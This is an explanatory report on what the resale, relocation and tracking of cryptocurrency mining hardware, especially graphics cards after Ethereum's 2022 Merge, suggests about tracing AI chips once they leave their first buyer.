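# What cryptocurrency mining hardware shows about the resale of AI chips

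## What is cryptocurrency mining hardware, and why compare it with AI chips?

Cryptocurrency mining hardware is computing equipment that people and companies, known as miners, use to earn newly issued digital coins. It ranges from gaming graphics cards in a spare room to warehouses full of machines built to do a single calculation. Twice in recent years, miners have had very large amounts of hardware they no longer wanted. In September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped paying for mining in a change its developers named the Merge, and miners lost the main source of income from millions of graphics cards in one day. More recently, bitcoin miners have begun unplugging machines to free up buildings and power connections for AI.

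The chips that train and run AI models are also expensive and portable, and governments that restrict their export want to know where they end up. Mining hardware has already been resold and relocated in large quantities, so its history may show how fast such equipment changes hands, how it crosses borders, and how much paperwork this creates.

### How proof of work pays, and when it stops paying

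Bitcoin is a shared public ledger of payments, with copies on thousands of computers and no bank in charge. About every ten minutes, one participant adds a new page, called a block. The method for choosing that participant is called proof of work.

A miner bundles recent payments into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. If that string, read as a number, falls below a target, the miner wins. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, because no faster method is known. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 49 mining firms, compares the process to a lottery in which computing power provides the tickets. Checking a winning ticket takes only one run of the formula, so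 every other computer on the network can do it immediately and reject a block that breaks the rules. The winner collects the fees on the payments plus new coins, which have been set at 3.125 bitcoin per block since April 2024.

When miners add machines, someone finds a winning guess sooner. Bitcoin's software therefore resets the target every 2,016 blocks, roughly every two weeks, to bring the average time between blocks back to ten minutes. Because of this adjustment, more computing power doesn't produce more coins, and a miner who keeps the same machines while competitors buy faster ones gets a shrinking share of the coins.

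Mining hardware becomes obsolete when its electricity costs more than it earns. Based on the Cambridge figures, a machine at the end of 2024 earned about 5.4 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second. The average machine in the survey used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. At $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price the surveyed firms paid, electricity for the same computing speed cost about 3 cents a day. The least efficient fleet used 71.4 joules, so its electricity cost 7.7 cents a day at that price, more than it earned. At $25 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price in the survey, the cost would fall to 4.3 cents and those machines would make money again. Electricity accounts for more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, so cutting other costs does little to help a machine where power is expensive. Old machines are therefore often worthless to their current owners but still worth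 something to buyers with cheaper electricity.

### Graphics cards and single-purpose machines

The first bitcoin miners used the ordinary processors in home computers. By October 2010 some had switched to graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple operations at the same time, as both drawing a game scene and guessing at hashes require. In 2013 manufacturers delivered the first application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that do only one job, in this case computing bitcoin's particular hash function. They use so much less electricity per guess that they soon replaced all other hardware in bitcoin mining.

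In exchange for that efficiency, a bitcoin ASIC can do nothing but mine. It cannot render a game or run an AI model, so its only possible second owner, apart from a recycler, is another miner, of bitcoin or of one of the few smaller coins that use the same calculation. There is still a market for used machines. Of the 31 firms that told the Cambridge researchers what they do with outdated machines, three-quarters said they sell, donate or repurpose them.

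Ethereum's designers instead chose a puzzle that relies heavily on memory, which suits consumer graphics cards and reduces the advantage of specialised chips. ASICs for Ethereum existed but were never prominent, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023), a study by computer scientists at ETH Zurich. Ethereum miners therefore mostly used graphics cards, which could still run video games after the Merge. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their cards to AI and other heavy computing.

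AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, descend from graphics cards and have the same range of uses, but they differ in price and in how they connect to one another. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, put the price of the H100 and its predecessor at $10,000 to $40,000 each. A new high-end bitcoin machine cost about $6,300, according to the Cambridge report. Gaming chips of similar power exchange data with one another more slowly than accelerators do, according to the essay, which makes them less suitable for large training runs. Accelerators resemble bitcoin machines more closely in ownership, since both are kept by the thousand in industrial halls, while many graphics cards belonged to hobbyists. Evidence about either kind of mining hardware may not apply to the other or to AI chips.

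### Counting machines from the outside

Hashrate is the number of guesses per second made by one machine or by a whole network. Anyone can work out the network's hashrate without reports from miners, because the ledger shows how hard the puzzle is and when each block arrived. In early 2025 a valid bitcoin block took about 480 sextillion guesses on average (480 followed by 21 zeros). Dividing by the 600 seconds between blocks gives 800 million trillion guesses per second, or 800 exahashes per second (EH/s).

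Individual blocks come early or late by chance, so analysts take averages. For each moment, Kiffer and colleagues added up the difficulty of all the blocks found in the previous hour and divided by 3,600 seconds. Most statistics sites instead divide the difficulty by the *expected* time between blocks. This works when mining activity is steady. But when a large fleet of machines switches off suddenly, the difficulty takes a while to adjust, so the estimate is inaccurate on the days that matter most here.

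Estimating the number of machines from the hashrate also requires an assumption about which models are running. Bitcoin's hashrate at the end of 2024 was 796 EH/s. If every machine had been an Antminer S21 Pro, a recent model from the dominant manufacturer, Bitmain, there would have been about 3.4 million machines, based on the Cambridge figures. If every machine had been an older S19, which makes 95 trillion guesses per second (TH/s), there would have been about 8.4 million. Hashrates also can't be compared across different puzzles. Ethereum's whole network ran at 873.9 TH/s a week before the Merge. Ten S19s have a higher combined hashrate, but they could not have mined Ethereum's coin, ether.

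Hashrate also doesn't show who the miners are. Anyone can join a mining network without permission, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that there is no central registry of participants. Most miners work through pools, groups that combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool's operator can infer roughly where its members' machines are, but everyone else sees only the pool's servers, which may be on another continent.

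### The Merge and the other episodes

Proof of stake, the system Ethereum adopted, replaces guessing with deposits. A participant, called a validator, locks up 32 ether as security, earns rewards for proposing and confirming blocks, and can lose some or all of the deposit for cheating or carelessness. This takes very little computing, and Hale (2022), writing for S&P Global, described validators with basic laptops. Ethereum's developers started a proof-of-stake chain alongside the old one on 1 December 2020 and joined the two on 15 September 2022. The network's own explainer, *The Merge*, estimates that energy use fell by about 99.95%. That figure covers only Ethereum, and some miners kept using their cards to mine other coins.

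Miners had years of warning about the Merge, though repeated delays kept the date uncertain. Owners who trusted the developers to go through with it could sell their hardware early, so resale connected with the Merge may have begun before it happened.

The Merge is one of five episodes that put mining hardware on the market or on the move.

- **2021, China's ban.** On 21 May a government committee called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", as China's State Council (2021), in *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks*, reported. Bitcoin's hashrate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June and was back at 193.64 EH/s, close to its earlier level, by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In September a further notice, also reported by China's State Council, strictly prohibited new mining projects. The ban sped up a shift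 already under way: Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found China's share of mining dropping sharply before the crackdown.
- **15 September 2022, the Merge.** Mining on Ethereum's main network ended, and its miners had to find other work for their cards or sell them.
- **2022, the credit failures.** Many bitcoin miners had taken out high-interest loans to expand and buy machines, as Blockworks' *Bitcoin Miner Core Scientific Files Bankruptcy, Stock Tanks 30%* (2022) recounts. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy on 21 December. Knauth and Lang (2022), in *Core Scientific files for bankruptcy as crypto winter bites*, described it as the latest in a string of failures, and reported that the company blamed low bitcoin prices and rising energy costs, among other things.
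- **April 2025, the tariff rush.** The United States announced steep tariffs on goods from the South-East Asian countries where manufacturers assemble many bitcoin machines, and American miners hurried to land their orders before the duties took effect.
- **2024 to 2026, the conversions.** Bitcoin miners began turning sites into data centres for AI chips. Core Scientific, two years after its bankruptcy, was among the first large ones, with the AI cloud company CoreWeave as its customer. The attraction is revenue: the Cambridge report puts colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling to a customer who brings the hardware, at $120 to $400 per megawatt-hour, against $80 to $151 for mining bitcoin. In mid-2024 the surveyed firms still gave 98.5% of their power to bitcoin, so nearly all of this change is recent.

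These episodes differ in how much warning owners had and in what they could do with the hardware afterwards. The Merge ended Ethereum mining everywhere, whereas after China's ban any machine could still earn money if it was moved abroad.

### Following a chip after its first sale

The first step in tracking AI accelerators is easy for a government. When the Asterisk essay appeared, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make advanced AI chips. Manufacturers mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove, and they know who first bought it. But that buyer may later sell the chip, lose it in a bankruptcy, ship it to a subsidiary abroad or throw it away, and the manufacturer's sales records would still list only the first buyer. A government that wants to know where the chips are therefore has to keep tracking them after the first sale.

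Proposals for doing so use three terms. A *registry* is a list of who owns each chip, kept by a government agency or another trusted body. The essay proposes updating it whenever a chip changes hands and including damaged and retired chips. A *transfer notice* is a report to the registry that a chip has a new owner or location, which keeps the list current. *Chain of custody* is an unbroken record of everyone who has held the chip, from the factory to its destruction.

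A registry can exist without a chain of custody. Suppose one company sells a chip to a second, which sells it to a third, and neither seller reports the sale. The registry still lists the first company as the owner, and nothing in the entry shows that it is out of date. If only the second company reports its sale, the registry's staff can at least see that the seller isn't the listed owner and ask how it got the chip.

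Mining hardware can change owners, move to another place, or drop out of the records, and the mining evidence is relevant to all three events. Any of them can happen alone. When an investor buys a mining company, the machines get a new owner but stay in their racks. A miner who trucked machines from China to Kazakhstan in 2021 moved them but still owned them. All three events happen together when somebody sells a used graphics card for cash to a buyer abroad.

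China also provides the clearest case of location records failing even though the machines may not have moved. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance mapped hashrate using locations that mining pools reported. Its map showed China's hashrate at practically zero in July and August 2021, then at 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. The Centre thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had routed their connections through foreign servers just after the ban and later became confident enough to use local ones. If so, much of the hardware that disappeared from the map and came back had been in China all along.

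Each kind of data records only some of these events. Hashrate shows that machines are running, but not where they are or who owns them. Customs records show a machine's declared destination. *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an International Monetary Fund study by Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), used Chinese and Hong Kong export data to estimate where mining takes place, because mining is "not directly observable". The study had to treat the recorded destination as the best available guide to where a machine was used, and it did not account for cross-border trade in second-hand machines.

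## How many graphics cards were mining Ethereum, and how many stayed in mining?

Nobody counted the graphics cards that mined Ethereum. Estimates are based on either the network's hashrate or the money miners spent, and both methods leave a wide range. Dividing the network's 873.9 TH/s on 7 September 2022 by the speed of an average card gives between 9 million and 22 million cards, mainly because estimates differ on what the average card was.

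### From hashrate to a number of cards

A card's speed is usually measured in megahashes per second (MH/s), or millions of guesses per second. On Ethash, Ethereum's puzzle, an AMD RX 590 from 2018 reached about 27 MH/s, according to *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of the emissions caused by crypto art. The Block's *Bitmain hints at hash rate specification of upcoming Ethereum ASIC miner* (2021) cites pool figures of 760 MH/s for eight of Nvidia's newer RTX 3080 cards, or 95 each. The RTX 3090 reached 120 to 130 MH/s, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Crypto mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. The table shows the size of the fleet for three assumed average speeds, with and without an allowance for ASICs.

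| Assumed speed of the average card | All hashrate from cards | ASICs supplied 10% | ASICs supplied 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MH/s | 21.8 million | 19.7 million | 15.3 million |
| 60 MH/s | 14.6 million | 13.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 100 MH/s | 8.7 million | 7.9 million | 6.1 million |

*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) provides some of the best evidence on the mix of cards. It estimated the network's energy use from the hardware miners used. On five days in late 2021, McDonald collected the names that miners had given their computers on Nanopool, a mining pool. Of about 200,000 names a day, around 8,000 mentioned a model of card, such as "3060Ti". These included both old and new models. The results match figures from HiveOS, a program for monitoring mining computers. A third of the AMD cards it covered were the RX 580, a close relative of the slow RX 590.

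The same study can support either end of the range. The median card in its benchmarks drew 109 watts, and the identifiable Nanopool computers averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt. Multiplying those figures gives 41 MH/s per card, which implies a fleet of about 21 million. But many Nanopool computers also clustered around 550 MH/s, which McDonald took to be rigs of six cards. That would mean 92 MH/s per card and a fleet of 9.5 million. Nanopool was also only a small part of the network. It found less than 3% of Ethereum's blocks in the month before the Merge, based on block counts in Kapengut and Mizrach (2022), *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake*.

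The number of cards is hard to estimate even for one company's purchase. Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021 and disclosed their combined hashrate, 1.6 TH/s. From this, McDonald could only estimate that it bought between 20,000 and 60,000 cards.

ASICs add a separate uncertainty, because a few of them can produce as much hashrate as many graphics cards. Bitmain's E9, which went on sale in July 2022, was meant to reach about 3,040 MH/s, as much as 32 RTX 3080s. Nobody knew how many Ethereum ASICs were running. *What will happen to miners after the Ethereum merge?* (Kassab, 2022) reports two guesses. Michael D'Aria, who ran the mining hardware dealer BitPro, guessed that ASICs made up 10% of miners, and the consultant Michael Carter guessed 20–30%. ASICs' share of hashrate may differ from their share of miners. If the two were the same, the higher guess would remove more than 4 million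 cards from the middle row of the table.

### Estimates from sales and spending

The most common published figure is 20 million cards, which also comes from dividing Ethereum's total hash rate by the rate of one card. On the day of the Merge, Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) calculated that 900 TH/s equalled 9.5 million RTX 3080s, then raised the figure to "closer to 20 million" because many cards were older and slower, which implies an average of 45 MH/s per card. DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) quotes a weekly count by a writer called RxBrad, who equated 1.59% of Ethereum's former mining with 232,000 RTX 3070s. That implies a total of 14.6 million cards. These figures differ only in the card assumed, so they don't confirm one another.

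Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, used business data from the mining company Luxor to value Ethereum's mining GPUs at $7.19 billion. That is an average of $330 a card for a fleet of 21.8 million, $490 for 14.6 million and $820 for 8.7 million. The estimate does little to narrow the range of fleet sizes, because faster cards cost more and the total fits a small fleet of fast cards about as well as a large fleet of slow ones.

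A third approach uses miners' spending. BitPro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021, and got 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022. Manufacturers shipped 73.55 million desktop graphics processors in those six quarters, so miners would have bought 19% of them. If manufacturers shipped the same number for laptops, which is a rough assumption, the miners' share of the total would be about 10%. Kiffer and colleagues cite this as "at least 10%", but the article says only that miners might have bought about 10%.

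The 14.2 million figure is close to the middle estimate from hashrate, but it leaves out cards bought before October 2020 and includes any that miners had sold by the time of the Merge. Cibean notes in *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in the last 18 months* that it also leaves out gamers who mined part-time. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought only about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, while BitPro's estimate of miners' spending implies an average of 2.4 million a quarter.

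Manufacturers didn't know how many cards went to miners either. In May 2022 the American securities regulator, the SEC, issued an order against Nvidia for not telling investors how much mining had raised its gaming sales in 2017. Nvidia's sales staff had believed that miners, mainly in China, accounted for much of the demand. But according to the law firm Goodwin's (2022) summary of the order, the company could not tell whether any particular gaming card went to a miner. It had only internal estimates.

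Nvidia reported separate revenue for one part of the fleet, the CMP series, a line of cards without display outputs that it launched in 2021 only for mining. The series brought in $550 million over four quarters, but Nvidia did not report how many cards it sold. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, combined that revenue with street prices and three guesses at which models sold best, and got totals from about 463,000 to 640,000 cards. The highest estimate is nearly 40% above the lowest, even with one seller and published revenue. These cards made up only about 3–4% of a fleet of 14.6 million.

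### Where the hashrate went

When Ethereum stopped paying miners, they could switch a graphics card to another coin in minutes. The realistic choices were smaller coins with puzzles that suited graphics cards, because an RTX 3090 would need about two weeks to earn one cent's worth of Bitcoin, by Neumueller's calculation in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*, a University of Cambridge article. F2Pool (2022), the second-largest Ethereum pool, reported that owners of graphics cards and owners of ASICs moved to these smaller coins within 24 hours.

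Kiffer and colleagues measured how much of Ethereum's hashrate moved to other proof-of-work coins. They checked the 100 largest by market value and kept those with a visible jump in hashrate around the Merge. They also included EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two breakaway versions of Ethereum that still paid for mining, for a total of about 20 coins.

To compare hashrates across coins, the researchers took 12 popular card models, six from Nvidia and six from AMD, and divided each card's speed on each alternative coin's puzzle by its speed on Ethash, Ethereum's puzzle. For Ergo, one of the larger alternatives, this ratio ranged from 1.72 to 2.45, with a median of 1.94. Ergo's hashrate rose by 123 TH/s between 7 and 15 September. If all the new cards were the model with the highest ratio, cards that had supplied 50 TH/s to Ethereum would explain the rise. At the median ratio, it would take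 64 TH/s.

The study's main results use the highest ratio for every coin. This assumes that each coin attracted the cards best suited to it, so that the fewest possible cards account for the increase. The result is a lower bound, provided the newcomers came from Ethereum. The total also leaves out any Ethereum miners who switched before the study's starting point on 7 September. Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with almost the same puzzle, had grown by more than 400% in the two months before the Merge, according to Haig's *Miners Pile Into Ethereum Classic Minutes After Merge as Hashrate Spikes 71%*, so more than half of its hashrate on 7 September was already new.

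At the peak on 15 September, at least 358 TH/s, or 41% of Ethereum's former hashrate, had reappeared on other coins. Using median ratios, the estimate is 418 TH/s, or 48%. Ethereum Classic received 227 of the 358 TH/s, Ergo 50, EthereumPoW 46 and Ravencoin 22. At 60 MH/s per card, 358 TH/s would be about 6 million cards.

Much of this mining soon stopped. Ethereum Classic's hashrate reached its record about 11 hours after the Merge, according to Forkast's *ETC mining hashrate reaches ATH after Merge*. Kiffer and colleagues found that the overall spike flattened within days and then shrank slowly. A month after the Merge, RxBrad counted 23.29% of Ethereum's former hashrate still running, with the equivalent of about 33,000 RTX 3070s shutting down every day. By 1 March 2023, when Kiffer and colleagues' study ended, at least 12% was left, which is about 105 TH/s, or 1.7 million cards at 60 MH/s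 each.

Neumueller calculated that nearly 80% of the combined hashrate of Ethereum and four other coins had disappeared by 4 March 2023. The calculation added the hashrates without converting between the coins' different puzzles, and the remaining 20% includes people who had been mining the smaller coins all along. Subtracting the 77 TH/s already on those coins before the Merge leaves 119 TH/s of newcomers, or 13% of Ethereum's former hashrate, which roughly agrees with the other study.

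### Why some miners carried on at a loss

The newcomers had to share each coin's more or less fixed payouts with the miners already there. Kapengut and Mizrach report that the reward for mining fell by about 84% on Ethereum Classic and 97% on Ravencoin within a day or so of the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues divided the dollar value of each coin's rewards and fees by the amount of Ethash-equivalent work, and found that after five months this figure had settled 87.7% below what Ethereum used to pay.

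After the Merge, mining other coins no longer covered the cost of electricity for most owners. On the day of the Merge, Tom's Hardware tested an RTX 3090 on the mining service NiceHash. The best coin earned $0.65 a day, while the card used $0.80 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A month later, according to RxBrad, no coin was profitable at that price. Even at 5 cents, less than 14% of the remaining mining was on coins that covered the electricity used by the card alone.

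A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera (2022) calculated in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* that other coins could take in 139 TH/s, about 16% of Ethereum's hashrate, before an average machine on 6-cent electricity stopped making money. The share that moved to those coins peaked on the first day at more than twice that level. By March it had fallen to around 12–14%, slightly below the calculated limit, so most of the miners who switched on 15 September stayed only briefly.

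Some of those who stayed had cheap power. In the same forecast, a miner paying 3 cents could have kept mining Ethereum Classic until its hashrate reached 282 TH/s, and one with an efficient ASIC until 460 TH/s. Others seem to have accepted losses. On forums, Kiffer and colleagues found miners betting that their coins would rise in price, and others who kept going out of conviction. Some wanted the heat, including one who warmed a workshop with mining rigs and wrote that this was cheaper than propane even when the mining lost money. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 12% they explain.

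### What hashrate can't show about the hardware

When a card stops mining, its hashrate disappears from the figures, whether the owner sold it, stored it, threw it away or went back to playing games on it. The cards that Hut 8 and HIVE moved to AI and other computing disappeared from the figures too. "We can only speculate what happened to the mining hardware used," Neumueller wrote, but he pointed to evidence that a good deal of it reached the second-hand market.

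The hashrate that stayed in mining is not much more informative. If a miner sold a rig to somebody with cheaper electricity who used it to mine Ethereum Classic, the measurements would be the same as if the first owner had kept the rig and mined that coin. Kiffer and colleagues used payment addresses to follow some mining pools from Ethereum to the other coins, but they could not follow the pool members, who own the machines. The same limit applies to Kapengut and Mizrach's conclusion that miners had not become validators. None of the ten most active addresses before the Merge was among the ten most active afterwards, but nearly all of the earlier ones belonged to pools, so a pool member who sold a few cards and deposited the proceeds as ether would not have shown up.

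Some people also stayed in mining without their graphics cards. Bitcoin's difficulty rose by 13.6% in the two weeks to 10 October 2022, partly because bitcoin machines were moving into space and using power that Ethereum miners had given up. Ethan Vera of Luxor, quoted by DSHR's Blog, estimated that about 4% of bitcoin's computing power had come over from Ethereum mining in those two weeks.

Early sellers are missing as well. F2Pool saw no significant outflow in the last days before the Merge, but Ethereum's hashrate had been falling since May and was 18.6% below its record by early September. The drop of about 200 TH/s is equivalent to 3.3 million cards at 60 MH/s each. Some of those cards may have been idle and still with their owners, because falling coin prices had made mining less profitable over the same months. But Harper knew of many miners who had sold theirs over the summer to get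 ahead of the rush.

The later figures are a doubtful measure of graphics cards because they may include many ASICs. Ethereum's ASICs could also mine Ethereum Classic, where most of the displaced hashrate went, and graphics card owners there complained to Haig on the day of the Merge that ASICs were crowding them out. If ASICs had supplied 10% of Ethereum's hashrate, or 87 TH/s, and all of them had moved to Ethereum Classic and stayed, they would account for more than four-fifths of the 105 TH/s that remained in March 2023. The rest would equal only about 300,000 graphics cards at 60 MH/s. This is an extreme case, but ASICs use less electricity per guess and could stay profitable for longer, so graphics cards probably supplied a smaller share of the remaining hashrate than of Ethereum's original hashrate.

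Later hashrates of other coins can't be used to tell how many of the 2022 cards stayed in mining. Ethereum Classic's hashrate was 211 TH/s in October 2026, about four times its level just before the Merge, according to MiningBoard's *Best Ethereum Classic Miners in 2026* (2026). But the machines the site ranks for mining the coin are all ASICs, and even the best of them loses 29 cents a day with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

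On the day of the Merge, at most about half of the fleet could be traced, and only as an anonymous total. That share fell to about a quarter after a month and about an eighth after less than six months, and part of it was ASICs. Assuming 60 MH/s per card, the equivalent of 7.6 to 8.6 million cards dropped out of the mining figures on the first day.

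## How quickly were the other cards sold, and who bought them?

Used graphics cards lost most of their value in the months before the Merge, and the number sold on eBay rose just after it. Very little is known about the buyers, because marketplaces showed prices but not buyers' names, and no study appears to have followed individual cards from a mining rig to a second owner. A few companies kept or bought mining cards and later used some of them for AI, but their fleets together equal about 1% of the cards that stopped mining on the first day.

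### Most of the price fall came before the Merge

*eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (Walton, 2023), a Tom's Hardware series that began in February 2021, has the most detailed price record. Each month Walton averaged the prices of completed eBay sales for each model. The table gives the price of one popular mining card, the RTX 3080, and daily sales of that card and of its generation (Nvidia's RTX 30 series and AMD's RX 6000 series). The figures for the second half of September are the monthly total minus a separate count for 1–14 September, published in Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

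| Period | Average price of an RTX 3080 | RTX 3080s sold per day | All cards of that generation sold per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $1,114 | 47 | 354 |
| June 2022 | $728 | 38 | 286 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | 29 | 246 |
| 15–30 September 2022 | $576 | 70 | 461 |
| October 2022 | $562 | 66 | 449 |
| November 2022 | $594 | 71 | 479 |
| December 2022 | $616 | 65 | 442 |
| January 2023 | $588 | 49 | 375 |
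| March 2023 | $537 | 44 | 366 |

The RTX 3080 averaged $665 in August 2022, 40% less than in April. Over the next seven months it lost another 19%. The more expensive RTX 3090 followed the same pattern over a longer period. It sold for $2,609 in January 2022, $957 in August and $789 in March 2023, so about 90% of the dollar decline came before September. Harper found that the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 each lost 60% or 61% of their value between August 2021 and August 2022.

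Card prices had also followed mining income down a year earlier. After China's ban, Ethereum mining income per unit of hashrate fell by 47% between May and June 2021, according to Harper. The RTX 3080's price fell by 11% in June and 16% in July. Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that new models may have contributed, because Nvidia had just released the RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti.

Many people expected prices to collapse a second time after the Merge. Tom's Hardware thought it very likely that a good part of the roughly 20 million mining cards would be sold within a month or two, and said prices were on the verge of a steep fall. Harper forecast that prices would fall a further 15% at best, 25% in the base case and 50% at worst by the end of the year.

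Prices fell less than even the mildest of those forecasts predicted. Between August and December, the RTX 3080 lost 7%, the RTX 3090 9% and the RTX 3070 14%. The RTX 3080's price in December was 1% higher than in the two weeks before the Merge. In November, nearly every card in Nvidia's RTX 30 series became more expensive, and Tom's Hardware wondered who was still paying $800 for a new RTX 3080.

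### eBay sales rose, but covered a tiny part of the fleet

On eBay, the rush to sell shows more clearly in the number of cards sold than in their price. Daily sales of the RTX 3080 more than doubled between the first and second halves of September, and sales of all cards in its generation rose by 87%. Sales stayed near that level until the end of the year. Some of the September jump may come from differences between the two counts, but the October to December figures are also well above those for April and June.

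Sales had declined earlier in the year, while prices were dropping fastest. Volume fell by 4% in June, which Tom's Hardware attributed to owners holding out for a recovery in coin prices, and by another 1.4% in July. Some miners did sell early, but the eBay figures don't show a large wave of sales before the Merge. Used prices can fall without such a wave, because buyers who expect a glut will offer less for a card today.

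Miners may not have caused the rise after the Merge either. Nvidia revealed its RTX 40 series later in September, which gave gamers a reason to sell their old cards, and November and December are usually busy months. Sales of the RX 5700 XT, an older AMD card that was popular with miners, didn't jump. They averaged 28 a day in the two weeks before the Merge and 24 a day in the two weeks after.

These numbers are very small compared with the mining fleet. Walton's counts for the RTX 30 and RX 6000 series and the generation before them add up to about 67,000 eBay sales between the Merge and the end of 2022. The equivalent of at least 7.6 million cards had stopped mining on the first day, so even if all the cards sold had come from mining, eBay would have handled less than 1% of the total. It would have needed more than 30 years to sell the rest at October's pace.

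The counts probably cover only eBay's American site, since prices are in dollars, and they leave out even older models such as the RX 580, which was common in mining rigs. They also include some cards that were never used for mining, such as new ones from scalpers, who buy scarce products to resell at a profit. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether every recorded sale had gone through, since buyers and sellers sometimes cancel. The eBay data are a reasonable guide to prices, but they can't show how quickly miners got rid of their cards.

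### How much of the fall was due to the Merge?

Cards were losing value for several reasons. Ethereum's price fell from about $3,700 to $2,700 in January 2022, and an RTX 3090 was soon earning less than $4 a day, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of June, ether and bitcoin had reached their lowest prices since January 2021, and mining firms were closing and selling their stock. These miners would have had a reason to sell even without Ethereum's plan to end mining.

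Manufacturers were also making too many new cards. Tom's Hardware explained in its May 2022 update that AMD and Nvidia forecast their sales six to twelve months ahead, so production planned during the boom reached shops after demand had weakened. TechPowerUp attributed the weaker demand to inflation, used mining cards and the age of the RTX 30 series, which had been on sale since September 2020. A Shanghai shopkeeper quoted in Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'* said nobody was buying new computers because of the coronavirus. The price of an RTX 3080 in that market had dropped from about 8,000 yuan to 5,000 in three months.

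Tom's Hardware reported that average prices for the RTX 30 and RX 6000 series fell by 10% in September, with much of the drop coming shortly after Nvidia revealed the RTX 40 series. Comparing August prices with October prices would therefore overstate the Merge's effect, because part of the fall was due to Nvidia's announcement.

Comparing a card that miners liked with one they liked less removes some of these influences. The RX 5700 XT is 30–38% faster in games than Nvidia's RTX 2060, a card of the same generation, but in April 2022 it cost 75% more on eBay. This suggests that buyers were paying extra for its mining ability. By December it cost less than the RTX 2060.

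| Period | RX 5700 XT | RTX 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $550 | $315 |
| August 2022 | $276 | $217 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $218 | $225 |
| December 2022 | $168 | $184 |

In the two weeks before the Merge, the price of the RX 5700 XT was 21% below its August average, while that of the RTX 2060 was 3% above. Inflation, a weak computer market or the approach of new models should have hurt both cards. After the Merge they fell at similar rates, 23% and 18%, so by then most of the extra value from mining had gone. This is only one pair of cards, and the RTX 2060 also had features for newer games that the RX 5700 XT lacked, but the timing is consistent with the market pricing in the Merge before it happened.

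Harper's data suggest the same. Mining income recovered somewhat during the summer of 2022, yet card prices kept falling. If coin prices had been the only cause, card prices should have steadied. The expected end of mining could explain why they didn't, but so could the oversupply of new cards. The data don't show exactly how much each cause contributed to the 60% annual fall, but they suggest that the crypto crash and oversupply caused much of it, and that the Merge affected prices mainly through expectations.

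It is less clear why the market held up afterwards. Tom's Hardware reported in its October update that the supply of RTX 30 cards seemed to have tapered off to match demand, and that shops were raising prices. The new RTX 40 cards were expensive, so older cards remained attractive. Black Friday also brought in buyers. Millions of mining cards may not have been for sale, because up to half of Ethereum's hashrate moved to other coins on the day of the Merge. Some owners also probably put their rigs into storage.

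### How miners sold their cards

Much of the evidence about how miners sold cards comes from China, and it consists mostly of screenshots and posts. In mid-2022, before the Merge had a firm date, Liu's *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523* reported that used RTX 30 cards were flooding Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The headline price of $523 (3,500 yuan) came from listings that a Twitter user had spotted, and was a quarter below the RTX 3080's official American price of $699.

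Another Twitter user found that some sellers advertised a low price and then asked $600 to $750 for an RTX 3080, so the advertised prices would have understated what buyers paid. Liu also suspected that many sellers were scalpers or owners of internet cafes, who buy gaming computers in bulk, rather than miners. If so, a count of Xianyu listings would have overstated the number of mining cards for sale.

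Other miners sold their cards in livestream auctions, showing piles of them on camera while viewers bid. According to a post on the Chinese site Baidu, cited by Liu, RTX 3060 Ti cards went for $300 to $350 in these auctions. The same model averaged $461 on eBay in June. The livestreams let miners sell many cards without writing a listing for each. There is no published count of the auctions or of the cards sold.

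Small operators also used local forums. PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* mentions an Australian who sold 19 RX 6700 XT cards for A$440 (US$303) each. The number of identical cards strongly suggests that they came from a mining rig, which can't be inferred from a single card on eBay.

Larger sales probably went through dealers or directly from one company to another. Such sales suit a miner with thousands of cards because the buyer takes the whole lot and handles the faulty ones. The best-documented bulk buyer is CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, which acquired tens of thousands of cards from struggling miners during an earlier crash, in 2018 and 2019. No comparable purchase is on record for 2022. Dealers such as BitPro traded in used mining hardware, but there are no public figures for brokers who bought by the pallet, so they could have handled most of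 the fleet or very little of it.

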